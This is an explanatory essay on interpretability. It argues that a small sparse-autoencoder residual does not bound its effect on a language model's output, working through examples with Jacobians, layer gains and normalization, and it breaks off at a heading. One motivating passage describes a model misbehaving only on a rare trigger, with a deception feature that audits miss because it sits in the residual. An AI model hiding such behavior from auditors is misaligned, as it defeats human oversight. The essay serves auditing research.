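# Why a small activation residual need not bound its behavioral effect

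## What a residual is and what it would mean to bound its effect

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and then scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks compute internally, often try to write an activation as a sum of known features. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for something a person can name, such as text in French. The sum almost never equals the activation exactly, and the difference between them is called the residual.

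The residual is often small relative to the activation, but that alone doesn't guarantee that its effect on the model's behavior is small. Two numbers are enough for a counterexample. Inferring a small effect from a small residual can be valid under additional conditions, but someone then has to show that a real model meets them.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers, which keep a running activation for each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that initially represents the token) and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its own result, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless a layer in between cancels it. The word "residual"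 in the name comes from this design, in which layers add to their input instead of overwriting it, and has nothing to do with dictionaries.

Attention blocks move information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a weight for every position up to that point, then copies in a weighted mix of the information from those positions.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each position separately. They multiply the activation by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply the results by a second matrix.

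Before a block reads the residual stream, a normalization step rescales the activation to a standard size, so the block's output depends far more on the activation's direction than on its length. After the last layer, a matrix turns the activation into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the model converts those scores into probabilities.

### The dictionary and the replacement test

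A dictionary is a learned set of feature directions, and the usual kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder takes an activation x, computes a strength for each of thousands or millions of features, and sets nearly all of them to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, then adds the results and a fixed offset to produce the reconstruction, x̂. Training reduces the squared length of x − x̂ while keeping the number of active features low. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

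The residual is e = x − x̂, so that

x = x̂ + e

holds exactly, by definition, however good or bad the dictionary is. Other names for e are reconstruction error and, in diagrams of a model's internal circuits, error node. A more colorful one is dark matter, which Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use for the variance in activations that an SAE leaves unexplained. That name needs some care. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, found it attached to three quantities with different denominators: missing activation variance, the share of influence in a circuit diagram that runs through error nodes, and the share of prompts for which researchers reached no satisfying explanation. Only the missing variance is a measure of the size of e.

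Researchers measure the effect of e by removing it. They run the model on a text up to the chosen layer, compute x̂ from x, replace x with x̂, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the output with the original model's output. The change is the behavioral effect of the residual. Researchers usually replace x at every position in the text at once, so a single run removes many residuals. Through attention, a residual early in the text can alter a prediction much later.

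The remaining layers keep their original weights during the test, so it is stricter than checking whether x̂ still contains the right information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a newly fitted readout may recover a fact from x̂ even when the frozen network processes x̂ differently from x.

### Measures of size and measures of effect

The simplest measure of size is the length of e, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This length means little by itself because activations differ so much in scale. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), who released dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, note in *Gemma Scope 2* that typical activation lengths vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. A more useful measure is therefore the relative length, ‖e‖/‖x‖.

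Papers more often report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of e over a dataset divided by the average squared distance of x from the dataset's mean. Squaring the lengths makes residuals look smaller than they are. For an early set of dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, Shi and colleagues list 65% as the minimum variance explained. A dictionary that explains 65% of the variance leaves residuals whose typical length is about 59% of the typical distance of x from the mean.

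It is also an average. McDougall and colleagues computed theirs over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens such as start-of-text markers. A worst-case figure would be the largest residual in a stated set of inputs, which can be far above the average. A bigger dictionary does not necessarily make residuals more uniform across inputs. Engels and colleagues found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly do poorly on the same contexts.

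The effect can also be measured in several ways. One can compare logits before and after the swap, or better, the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. KL divergence compares the whole next-token distribution before and after the swap. Many papers report the rise in cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. One can also have the model generate text and check whether it differs.

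Within one family of SAEs, the size of the residual can track its effect fairly well. Gao and colleagues held the number of active features fixed, varied only the size of the SAE, and found that squared error and KL divergence followed a clean power law. The relation broke when they changed the number of active features after training. It also differed between SAE designs. At the same squared error, their SAEs increased the model's loss less than other types did.

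Other releases show a similar mismatch between the size of the residual and its effect on behavior. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubled the target number of active features in dictionaries for a small Qwen3 model, from 80 to 160. Explained variance barely changed, but the model generally performed better on the reconstructions. McDougall and colleagues found roughly equal unexplained variance at three kinds of site, but a consistently higher loss when the replaced activation was the residual stream. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries the accumulated output of all earlier layers, so removing an equal share of it takes more away from later layers.

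How large an effect looks also depends on how it is measured. When Gao and colleagues put their largest SAE into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline that sets the activation to zero. Zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. By their preferred measure, however, GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

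### A residual of half a percent that reverses a choice

Suppose an activation has just two entries, x = (100, 0.5), and the dictionary has learned only the first direction. Then x̂ = (100, 0) and e = (0, 0.5). The model outputs either the token "yes" or the token "no", and the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is 0.01 times the first entry minus 4 times the second.

The difference is 1 − 2 = −1 with the real activation, so the model outputs "no", and 1 − 0 = +1 with the reconstruction, so it outputs "yes".

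| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of e | 0.5 |
| Length of e relative to x | 0.5% |
| Squared length of e relative to x | about 0.0025% |
| Logit difference, "yes" minus "no" | −1 with x, +1 with x̂ |
| Probability of "yes" | 27% with x, 73% with x̂ |
| KL divergence | 0.46 nats |
| Token chosen | "no" with x, "yes" with x̂ |

The model weights the tiny second entry 400 times as heavily as the huge first entry, which it hardly uses. Later sections call this weight per unit of length the gain. When a dictionary is trained on squared error, its training goes almost entirely toward reconstructing the first entry.

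The numbers are invented, but the lopsided geometry is common in real models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models, in which a few enormous values at particular dimensions and positions push between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle layers onto a single direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, then

unexplained share overall = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere).

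SAEs reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the second is multiplied by a very small number. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The unexplained share outside that direction was about 890 times the overall unexplained share.

The analogy is limited because the large entry in the example hardly matters, whereas real models use the dominant direction to steer attention. Still, the reconstruction error outside that direction did cause damage. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before applying the SAE and added it back exactly afterward, they reduced the damage in the replacement test by up to 44% in the affected models.

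Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a part built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive and a remainder. The sensitive part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the matching part of a second concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. In this trained language model, the small component therefore had most of the effect on the output. However, the experimenters chose the sensitive directions for their influence on the output, and the sensitive part is not the residual of any SAE, so the result leaves open whether SAE dictionaries miss it. Shi and colleagues also found no replication of the experiment.

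### The claim, stated exactly

People want a bound so that they can disregard a short e without working out what it contains. Suppose an auditor checks a model's answer and finds that none of the known features for deception was active. That finding covers only x̂, but the model ran on x, so e could still contain an unprobed feature, which is something the model represents and uses but that no tested dictionary element or probe stands for. Working out what is in e is hard, and McDougall and colleagues list how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters in practice, among the field's open problems. Measuring the length of e takes only one pass through the dictionary. If a short e guaranteed a small effect, the auditor could use that measurement to rule out a decisive contribution from e.

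For an input already in hand, the replacement test gives the effect of the residual directly and nobody needs a bound. The bound is for inputs that nobody has tested. So the claim has to read something like this:

> For every input in a stated set, replacing x by x̂ changes behavior by at most C times the length of e, where C is known and small enough that this bound rules out the change in behavior at issue.

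(Where the test replaces many positions at once, e is all their residuals strung together into one long vector.)

The words "for every" distinguish a bound from the correlations and power laws above. An average KL divergence as small as 0.001 still allows one token in a thousand to have a divergence of 1, over twice the amount that reversed the choice in the example. Such rare, large divergences are the concern when a model might misbehave only on a rare trigger.

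C must also be known, because some C nearly always exists. On any finite set of inputs, one can find it by dividing each effect by the length of its residual and taking the largest ratio, but that requires running every test the bound was supposed to make unnecessary. *ModHiFi* (2025), a method for removing parts of trained networks, proves that errors at an intermediate layer limit errors at the output. The limit depends on each layer's Lipschitz constant, the most by which that layer can stretch a difference. *ModHiFi* never computes those constants, so C remains unknown. It uses the theorem as motivation and relies on a strong measured correlation between its fidelity score and the effect of removing a component. This is reasonable for pruning because one can test the pruned network afterwards, but an auditor trying to exclude something unseen has no such check.

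In the two-number example, the residual is not small enough. C is known to be about 4 and the residual has length 0.5, so the bound is 4 × 0.5 = 2. This bound is as tight as possible, since the change that occurs is also 2. But the model preferred "no" by a margin of only 1, so the residual would have to be shorter than 0.25, a quarter of a percent of the length of x, to guarantee the choice.

Real networks usually have the opposite problem, a C so large that the guarantee rules out almost nothing. *BALF* (2025), which presents a method for compressing networks, proves a limit on how far compression can shift the output but calls that limit "informative rather than practical." The limit multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference, so thirty layers that can each at most double a difference give a factor of about a billion.

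## Why the direction of an error matters as much as its length

Two errors of equal length can have very different effects on a trained language model's output, because later layers respond strongly to a few directions in activation space and only weakly to most others. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch an error gives the effect of an error that points in the worst possible direction at every layer, which real errors rarely do.

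### The first-order rule

At a given token position, the remaining layers compute the logits f(x) from the activation x. The replacement test compares f(x) with f(x̂). Since x̂ = x − e, the result depends on how f changes as the activation moves from x along −e.

Over a tiny step, each logit changes by a sum. Every entry of the activation contributes its own change times the derivative of the logit with respect to that entry. The Jacobian, J, is the table of all these derivatives, with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per entry of the activation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives typical dimensions of about 50,000 rows and 2,000 to 8,000 columns. If the derivatives stay nearly constant between x and x̂, the tiny steps add up to

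f(x̂) − f(x) ≈ −J e.

Replacing J with its average along the straight line from x to x̂ would make the approximation exact, so the approximation's error depends on how much J varies along that line.

For a choice between two tokens, only the difference between their two rows counts. Call that difference g. Replacing x with x̂ then changes the gap between the two logits by about

−g · e = −‖g‖ ‖e‖ cos θ,

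where θ is the angle between g and e. The length of the residual is one factor of three. In the two-number example, g was (0.01, −4) and the residual lay along the second entry, so it had practically the largest effect that its length allowed. An error of the same length along the first entry would have moved the logit difference by 0.005 instead of 2.

For small changes in the logits, KL divergence is about half the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its probability. In the two-number example, this approximation gives 0.39 nats, while the true value is 0.46. Because KL divergence grows with the square of the logit change, an error with twice the gain of another produces about four times the KL divergence at the same length. This matters when papers report their results as ratios of KL.

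### The largest gain and the typical gain

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition. For J, this is a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a number σᵢ, its singular value. An error of length 1 along vᵢ changes the logits by a vector of length σᵢ, so the singular values are the gains of these directions, listed from largest to smallest. Any other error is a mix of them. If cᵢ is its component along vᵢ, then

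‖J e‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …

The largest possible gain is σ₁, and an error reaches it only by pointing entirely along v₁. A bound that has to hold for every direction must use σ₁. A random direction usually has a much lower gain. In a space of d dimensions, its squared length divides evenly among the directions on average, with a share of 1/d for each. Its typical gain (strictly, the root mean square) is therefore

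√((σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / d) = ‖J‖_F / √d,

where ‖J‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of J. The gap between the largest gain and the typical one is widest when a single singular value dwarfs the rest. It is then a factor of √d, which is 64 for an activation with 4,096 entries.

Suppose an activation has 1,000 entries, five of the directions vᵢ have a gain of 10, and the other 995 have a gain of 0.1. Here are three errors, all of length 0.5:

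| Direction of the error | Gain | Length of the change in logits |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five high-leverage directions | 10 | 5 |
| Random | about 0.71 | about 0.36 |
| One of the other 995 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The effects of the first and last errors differ by a factor of 100. If both KL divergences were small enough for the squared relation to hold, they could differ by a factor of about 10,000. On average, only 0.5% of the random error's squared length lies in the five high-leverage directions, but that part accounts for 98% of its squared effect. Someone who tested only random errors of length 0.5 would underestimate the worst case by a factor of 14.

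The Jacobians of real models also amplify some directions much more than others. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) computed the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to the model's final layer, averaged over many contexts. Its singular values fall off rapidly, so a small number of directions carry most of the gain. *Shaped SAEs* calls the other directions quiet and cautions that they may still carry meaning. A direction that matters in only a few contexts can also look quiet in the average, which is a problem for anyone worried about rare behavior.

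*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) avoided the averaging by computing separate Jacobians for individual tokens, from the middle block to the last. It used four models with up to 14 billion parameters and 96 prompts in several languages and kinds of code. The paper fit power laws to the singular values. Under a power law, the values decline steadily with rank, with no sharp drop between the directions that matter and those that don't. The concentration can be extreme across the whole depth of a model. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) estimated that the effective number of directions surviving from the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B to its last is about seven out of 4,096.

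### SAE residuals against random errors of the same length

None of this shows which way the residual of an actual dictionary points. Wes Gurnee ran an early direct test in 2024 on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Gurnee replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction and, separately, with a random point at exactly the same distance from the original, so any difference between the two outcomes had to come from the direction of the error.

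The test covered 2 million tokens. For SAEs on the residual stream, the reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point, depending on the layer. If the changes were small enough for the squared relation to hold, the residuals had about 1.5 to 2.1 times the gain of a random direction. Gurnee found that the gap was not caused by SAEs' tendency to produce reconstructions that are slightly too short. For SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, so in some layers the SAE's error changed the output slightly less than a random one did.

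These swaps changed every position in the text at once, so the SAE's larger effect might arise because residuals at neighboring positions resemble one another and add up, while independent random errors partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee also replaced the activation at only the 32nd token in 16,000 contexts. All the effects shrank, but the SAE's reconstruction still produced more than twice the KL divergence of the random point at that token. The same was true at the next token in every layer but the last. Accumulation across positions therefore can't be the main cause. The gap varied a great deal from token to token, with many reconstructions about as harmless as the random points and many others far worse.

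Engels and colleagues summarize the finding with Gurnee's word, "pathological", which suggests that SAEs lose something especially important. But there may be another explanation, because the random points used for comparison changed the model's output unusually little.

### Random errors that resemble real activations

Gurnee's random errors were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and barely along others, so training rarely exposed later layers to changes along the low-variance directions. Much of an isotropic error's length lies along those directions. Any error that resembles a realistic change in activations might therefore do more damage than an isotropic one, whether or not an SAE produced it.

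Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with more realistic errors. In one version, the error's direction was the difference between two random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as GPT-2 small's activations, so the vectors varied as much as real activations do in each direction. In another, it was the difference between two real activations from the model's runs on ordinary text. Neither direction depends on the original activation, the one to which the error is added. Earlier work had pointed errors from the original activation toward another one, which partly subtracts the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that errors containing this subtraction change the output more.

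Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap Gurnee found between SAE errors and isotropic errors. Much of the gap disappeared when they compared SAE errors with the realistic errors instead, which gave an average KL divergence generally close to that of the SAE reconstruction. The match varied considerably by layer. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs of several sparsity levels, but Lee and Heimersheim leave open why other layers differ.

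A formula makes clear what each comparison tests. If a set of errors has covariance matrix C and an average of zero, its mean squared effect divided by its mean squared length is

tr(J C Jᵀ) / tr(C),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For isotropic errors C is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the ratio reduces to ‖J‖_F²/d, the square of the typical gain above. Gurnee's comparison thus tests whether SAE residuals have more gain than directions in general, and they do. Lee and Heimersheim's tests whether residuals have more gain than the directions in which activations normally vary, and in GPT-2 small they mostly don't.

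This removes most of the reason to think that SAE residuals are unusually damaging for their size, but it doesn't make length a reliable guide to behavioral effect. The isotropic and covariance-matched errors had the same length, yet the isotropic ones produced much less KL divergence for every SAE in the comparison. This second example of equal lengths having unequal effects doesn't depend on anything peculiar to SAEs. The result also gives an auditor little reassurance, because a residual that does about as much damage as the difference between two real activations has the effect of ordinary content, which an auditor would not want to miss.

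It is less clear whether covariance captures everything about direction. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved activations in an early layer toward a target in small steps and recorded where the final-layer activation changed fastest. On average, this happened after about 21 units when the target was another real activation, and after about 26 when it was a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations. But both moves partly subtract the original activation. When Lee and Heimersheim left that subtraction out, they found almost no difference between real and covariance-matched directions, so covariance probably accounts for most of the average effect. They caution that they relied on averages and that the pattern was less clear in the individual curves they examined.

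### Where length does predict effect

The best evidence that size predicts effect is the power law that Gao and colleagues found among SAEs that differed only in dictionary size. The formula could explain this law if a larger SAE leaves residuals that are shorter but spread over the same mix of directions. C then shrinks without changing shape, so tr(J C Jᵀ)/tr(C) stays constant and the effect depends only on the size. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it also fits the exception they found. When they let a trained SAE use far more active features than it had used in training, the squared error got substantially worse while the language model's loss changed less. The added error must have had a lower gain than the original error.

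Engels and colleagues also found evidence that length is a guide to an error's effect, in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. They fitted a linear map that predicts the residual from the activation, which split each residual into a predictable part and a remainder. A new SAE trained on the remainder reconstructed it less well than one trained on the predictable part did with its own target, and its features were harder to interpret. Yet when they put each part into the model, it raised the loss in proportion to its size. So length can be a fair guide even across quite different kinds of error. However, they sorted the error by how predictable it was, and had no particular reason to expect this to separate high-gain errors from low-gain ones.

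The relation is weaker for behaviors more specific than average loss. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B and measures how well the separate effects of features predict their combined effect. Over 1,800 prompts for each of three behaviors, unexplained variance had correlations of −0.01 to −0.11 with mistakes about the sign of the combined effect, so prompts with more unexplained variance had no more such mistakes, and if anything slightly fewer. A score built from the features' effects on the output predicted these mistakes better, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. The paper tests combinations of known features, not the removal of e, but its result is still relevant because people use unexplained variance as a general measure of a dictionary's quality.

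*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) found that the local gain and the distance a rewording moved the activation both helped rank rewordings by how likely they were to make a model fail. But interventions matched on summary numbers of this kind still had different effects depending on their direction.

### Dictionaries trained on the output

If direction matters this much, it should be possible to train an SAE whose residuals are long but have little effect, by steering its errors into directions that barely change the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They ran each reconstruction through the rest of the frozen model and trained the SAE to reduce the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original one, instead of penalizing squared error.

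At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with about 40 features active per token, an ordinary SAE raised the model's loss by 0.228 and an end-to-end SAE raised it by 0.099. For a loss increase of about 0.145, the ordinary SAE needed 69 active features and the end-to-end SAE needed 28. Yet the end-to-end reconstructions led to activations much further from the originals at every later layer. Ranking the SAEs by squared error would therefore have favored the ordinary one, even though it did more damage to the model's text predictions.

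Lee and Heimersheim later lengthened the residuals of these SAEs while keeping their directions fixed. KL divergence stayed low up to a length of around 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. So errors in these directions have little effect only up to a certain length, and a Jacobian computed at x would not predict the rise beyond it.

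A small change in output may mean that the end-to-end SAE discarded only material the model doesn't use, or that the reconstruction reaches the same output by a different route. Braun and colleagues found some reason to suspect the second, because end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points learned quite different features. They therefore trained a variant that also penalizes squared error at all later layers. The variant kept most of the efficiency gain, and its errors in later layers were very close to those of the ordinary SAE. In one case, they identified a direction that mattered little to the output, which the ordinary SAE reproduced faithfully and the variant did not.

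End-to-end training is a weak basis for a bound because the training text determines which directions are treated as having little effect. A dictionary can learn to drop a direction that barely affects the model's output on ordinary web text but strongly affects it on an input that wasn't in the training text.

Later work suggests that much of the avoidable damage comes from very few directions. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and added KL divergence to the objective only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this removed 20 to 50% of the rise in loss. Two other corrections, small adapters in the language model and a linear map after the SAE, worked about as well, but combining the methods added little. An adapter of rank 2, which can correct an SAE's weights along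 only two directions, captured more than half of the benefit. Karvonen suggests that training on squared error leaves a common, easily correctable source of error. However, on tests of how useful the features are for interpretability, some scores rose and others fell.

The same mismatch appears when SAEs replace activations at several layers in one run. Much of a layer's activation is predictable from an earlier layer, so Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from each selected layer to the next and trained the later SAE only on what the map couldn't predict. At four layers of Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78.0 to 86.4% of the variance in the original activations, against 82.3 to 90.2% for ordinary SAEs. But they preserved the model's loss better at every level of sparsity when each SAE worked from clean activations. In a more demanding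 test, where each SAE received activations already altered by earlier replacements, they did worse than ordinary SAEs with few active features and better with 160 or more.

On Gemma-2-9B, with 500 million training tokens per SAE, the difference was larger. In the demanding test, ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 and the new ones by 0.74 to 1.09, depending on the spacing between the layers. Direction probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the new method also lets later reconstructions draw on features active at earlier layers and keeps each SAE's input closer to its training inputs. The ordinary SAEs explained more variance, so choosing between the two sets on that measure alone would have selected the one that raised the loss more.

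### Parts of a residual that help and parts that hurt

A residual can also contain material that the model predicts better without. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ScopeSAE*, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. For each token they computed the gradient of the log-probability of the next token. To first order, a small change to the activation affects that log-probability only through its component along the gradient. They used the gradients to pick the most influential layer for each token and trained one SAE on the selected activations. Then they split each residual into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each part back to the reconstruction separately.

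| Activation put into the model | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | 3.778 |
| Reconstruction plus the part along the gradient | 3.667 |
| Reconstruction plus the perpendicular part | 4.108 |

The part of the residual along the gradient was useful information that the SAE had lost. The average absolute cosine between the residual and the gradient was 0.0103, so this part had only about 1% of the residual's length, yet restoring it improved the loss by 0.111. Restoring nearly all the rest worsened the loss by 0.330. Per unit of length, the part along the gradient changed the loss roughly thirty times as much as the rest did.

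Adding both parts back restores the original activation, so the model did about 0.20 better with the SAE's reconstruction than with its own activations. Picking layers by the model's own top prediction worked just as well as picking them by the true next token, so the gain did not depend on knowing that token. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the SAE filters out material that interferes with the prediction.

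Removing this residual lowered the loss but changed the model's output a great deal, so the loss alone would be a misleading measure of its behavioral effect. The KL divergence from the original model was more than four times that of an ordinary SAE with the same number of active features, and the squared error was nearly twice as large. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to bring the output distribution back toward the original, the KL divergence fell by 80% and the improvement in loss disappeared.

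The perpendicular part also shows a limit of the first-order rule. By construction, it has no first-order effect on the log-probability whose gradient defined it, yet it produced the larger of the two changes. This may be because the residual is long enough that the gradient changes substantially between x and x̂, because the effect reaches other tokens, or both. Each gradient covers only the prediction at its own position, while attention carries the altered activation into later predictions.

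## How later layers enlarge or shrink an error

The Jacobian J from an activation to the logits gives the combined gains of all the remaining layers. These gains build up block by block, as each block adds a response to the error in its input that can cancel the error, enlarge it or change its direction. A rescaling step can also magnify an error whose length had not changed before that step.

### One block

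A small error e goes through each block in three steps: normalization, the block's own computation, and addition to the residual stream.

The usual form of normalization, RMS normalization, divides the activation x by the root mean square of its entries, so the result always has length √d. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) derives the Jacobian of this operation. The Jacobian removes the part of the error e that points along x, because changing the length of x doesn't change the normalized result. It multiplies the rest of e by √d/‖x‖, so when the activation is long, little of the error reaches the block.

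The block's own computation then enlarges or shrinks the error by a factor, or gain, that depends on the error's direction. Jaca and colleagues measured these gains for the MLP blocks of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. The largest gain exceeded 1 in every layer, and the average squared gain over random directions exceeded 1 in all but the first few. Attention's largest gain also exceeded 1 in every layer. These gains apply to the error after normalization has rescaled it, so they don't by themselves determine whether the error in the residual stream grows.

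That depends on the addition. Let J_k stand for the normalization and computation of block k taken together. The error then leaves the block as e + J_k e, or (I + J_k)e, where I is the identity matrix, and its squared length is

‖e + J_k e‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖J_k e‖² + 2 e · J_k e.

A residual block adds its response r to the incoming error e, so the squared length of the new error is |e|² + |r|² + 2e·r. The error shrinks only if 2e·r is negative and larger in magnitude than |r|². If e has length 1 and r has length 0.5 in the opposite direction, the error shrinks to length 0.5. If r also has a perpendicular component of length 1, the error grows to length 1.12.

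Trained models often produce opposing responses. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers, each an attention block plus an MLP block, add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, a layer's contribution pointed partly against that of the previous layer, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Scaling up a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the opposition is a response to the earlier layer.

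They then used Jacobians to find the directions in which a layer of Llama 3.1 8B opposes an error. The layer's response pointed against the error in about 3,000 of 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Along the directions in which the previous layer had written most, the responses clustered near −1, which erases the error, and near +0.5, which lengthens it by half. These values measure only the part of the response that lies along the error, so a sideways part could still lengthen some errors in the 3,000 opposed directions.

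The next layer would have removed some of what a dictionary misses anyway. But an error in a direction that later layers amplify matters more than its length suggests.

### Many blocks in a row

After n blocks, the error is

(I + J_n) … (I + J_2)(I + J_1) e.

For two blocks, multiplying this out gives e + J_1e + J_2e + J_2J_1e. The first term is the original error, the next two are each block's response to it, and the last is the second block's response to the first block's response. The error disappears only if the last three terms cancel the first.

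Small changes in an error's length compound across layers. If every layer lengthens an error by 10%, it is about 17 times as long after 30 layers, since 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17.4. If every layer shortens it by 10%, about 4% of its length remains. Two errors that start at the same length can therefore differ in length by a factor of more than 400 after 30 layers.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* describes such growth with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, a quantity from chaos theory. This is the logarithm of the gain over T layers, divided by T. A 17-fold gain over 30 layers gives an exponent of about 0.095 per layer. Computing the exponent requires the whole product of Jacobians, because the error changes direction as it passes through the layers, and a layer's gain can be very different for the new direction than for the original one.

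### Growth despite small eigenvalues

Each layer's eigenvalues may not show whether an error will shrink before it reaches the output. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor. If all of a matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks every error toward zero. But a transformer has only a few dozen layers, which may be too few for the error to shrink.

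Take the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), whose eigenvalues are both 0.9. It shortens the error (1, 0) by 10% at every step. The error (0, 1) has the same length but a very different history:

| Times applied | Error | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (5, 0.9) | 5.1 |
| 2 | (9, 0.81) | 9.0 |
| 9 | (19.4, 0.39) | 19.4 |
| 30 | (7.1, 0.04) | 7.1 |
| 55 | (0.93, 0.003) | 0.93 |

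Both entries decay at each step, but the second also adds five times its value to the first. For nine steps, the first entry gains more than it loses. After 30 steps, about the depth of a mid-sized language model, the error is still seven times its original length, and it only becomes shorter than its original length after 55 steps.

Matrices that can do this are called non-normal. A normal matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Its largest gain equals the size of its largest eigenvalue, so small eigenvalues guarantee shrinking. In a non-normal matrix, the largest gain can be far greater than the size of any eigenvalue.

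The example also shows why multiplying worst-case gains overestimates how much an error can grow. One application can stretch an error by a factor of at most 5.16. Multiplying nine such factors gives about 2.6 million, but nine applications stretch no error by more than about 19.4. An error that gets the large stretch ends up mostly in the first entry, where the next application has a gain of only 0.9.

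### Cancellation followed by normalization

An error can also gain influence without growing in length if the rest of the activation gets smaller.

In the two-number example, x = (100, 0.5) and the dictionary misses the 0.5. Normalization divides both entries by their root mean square, about 70.7, which turns the small entry into 0.007. A block that takes this normalized activation as input therefore receives almost the same input for x and x̂. If a later layer subtracts 99.9 from the first entry, leaving (0.1, 0.5), the root mean square drops to 0.36. The next normalization then turns the same 0.5 into 1.39, almost 200 times its earlier normalized value.

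With the reconstruction, the same subtraction leaves (0.1, 0), which normalization turns into (1.41, 0), compared with (0.28, 1.39) in the original run. The two normalized activations differed by 0.5% of their length before the cancellation and by about 127% after it, although the length of the residual stayed at 0.5. Someone who measured the residual only as a share of x would not have foreseen this, because the share was small only due to a large entry in x that a later layer would remove.

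Language models do write huge values into their activations and cancel them later. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these values, which also distort the explained variance of SAEs, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and MLP blocks, the fourth block writes them into a few entries of the activation. They stay there until block 62 writes values of matching size and opposite sign. The blocks in between add values to the same entries that are two to three orders of magnitude smaller. In Llama 3 8B, the last block cancels the huge values, immediately before the final normalization.

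Between the layers where the huge values appear and disappear, normalization shrinks the other entries so much that the blocks receive nearly identical inputs for different tokens with these values. An error in the other entries at such a position would therefore have little effect on the blocks for most of the model's depth. But it would remain in the residual stream, and once the huge values disappeared, the final normalization would restore it to full size.

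This happens at only a few positions, almost always the first token and delimiters such as periods and newlines. For most positions, Sun and colleagues' finding gives no reason to expect a 200-fold magnification. But a bound has to cover every position, and the token after a newline can matter as much as any other.

Interventions confirm the role of the large entry. In video-generating transformers, *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) found that erasing this entry at selected tokens made the blocks write more strongly to the residual stream, while amplifying it made them write more weakly. The same rescaling can also reduce damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that removing an attention head tends to reduce the activation's norm, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left, which partly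 compensates for the loss.

### The gains of trained models

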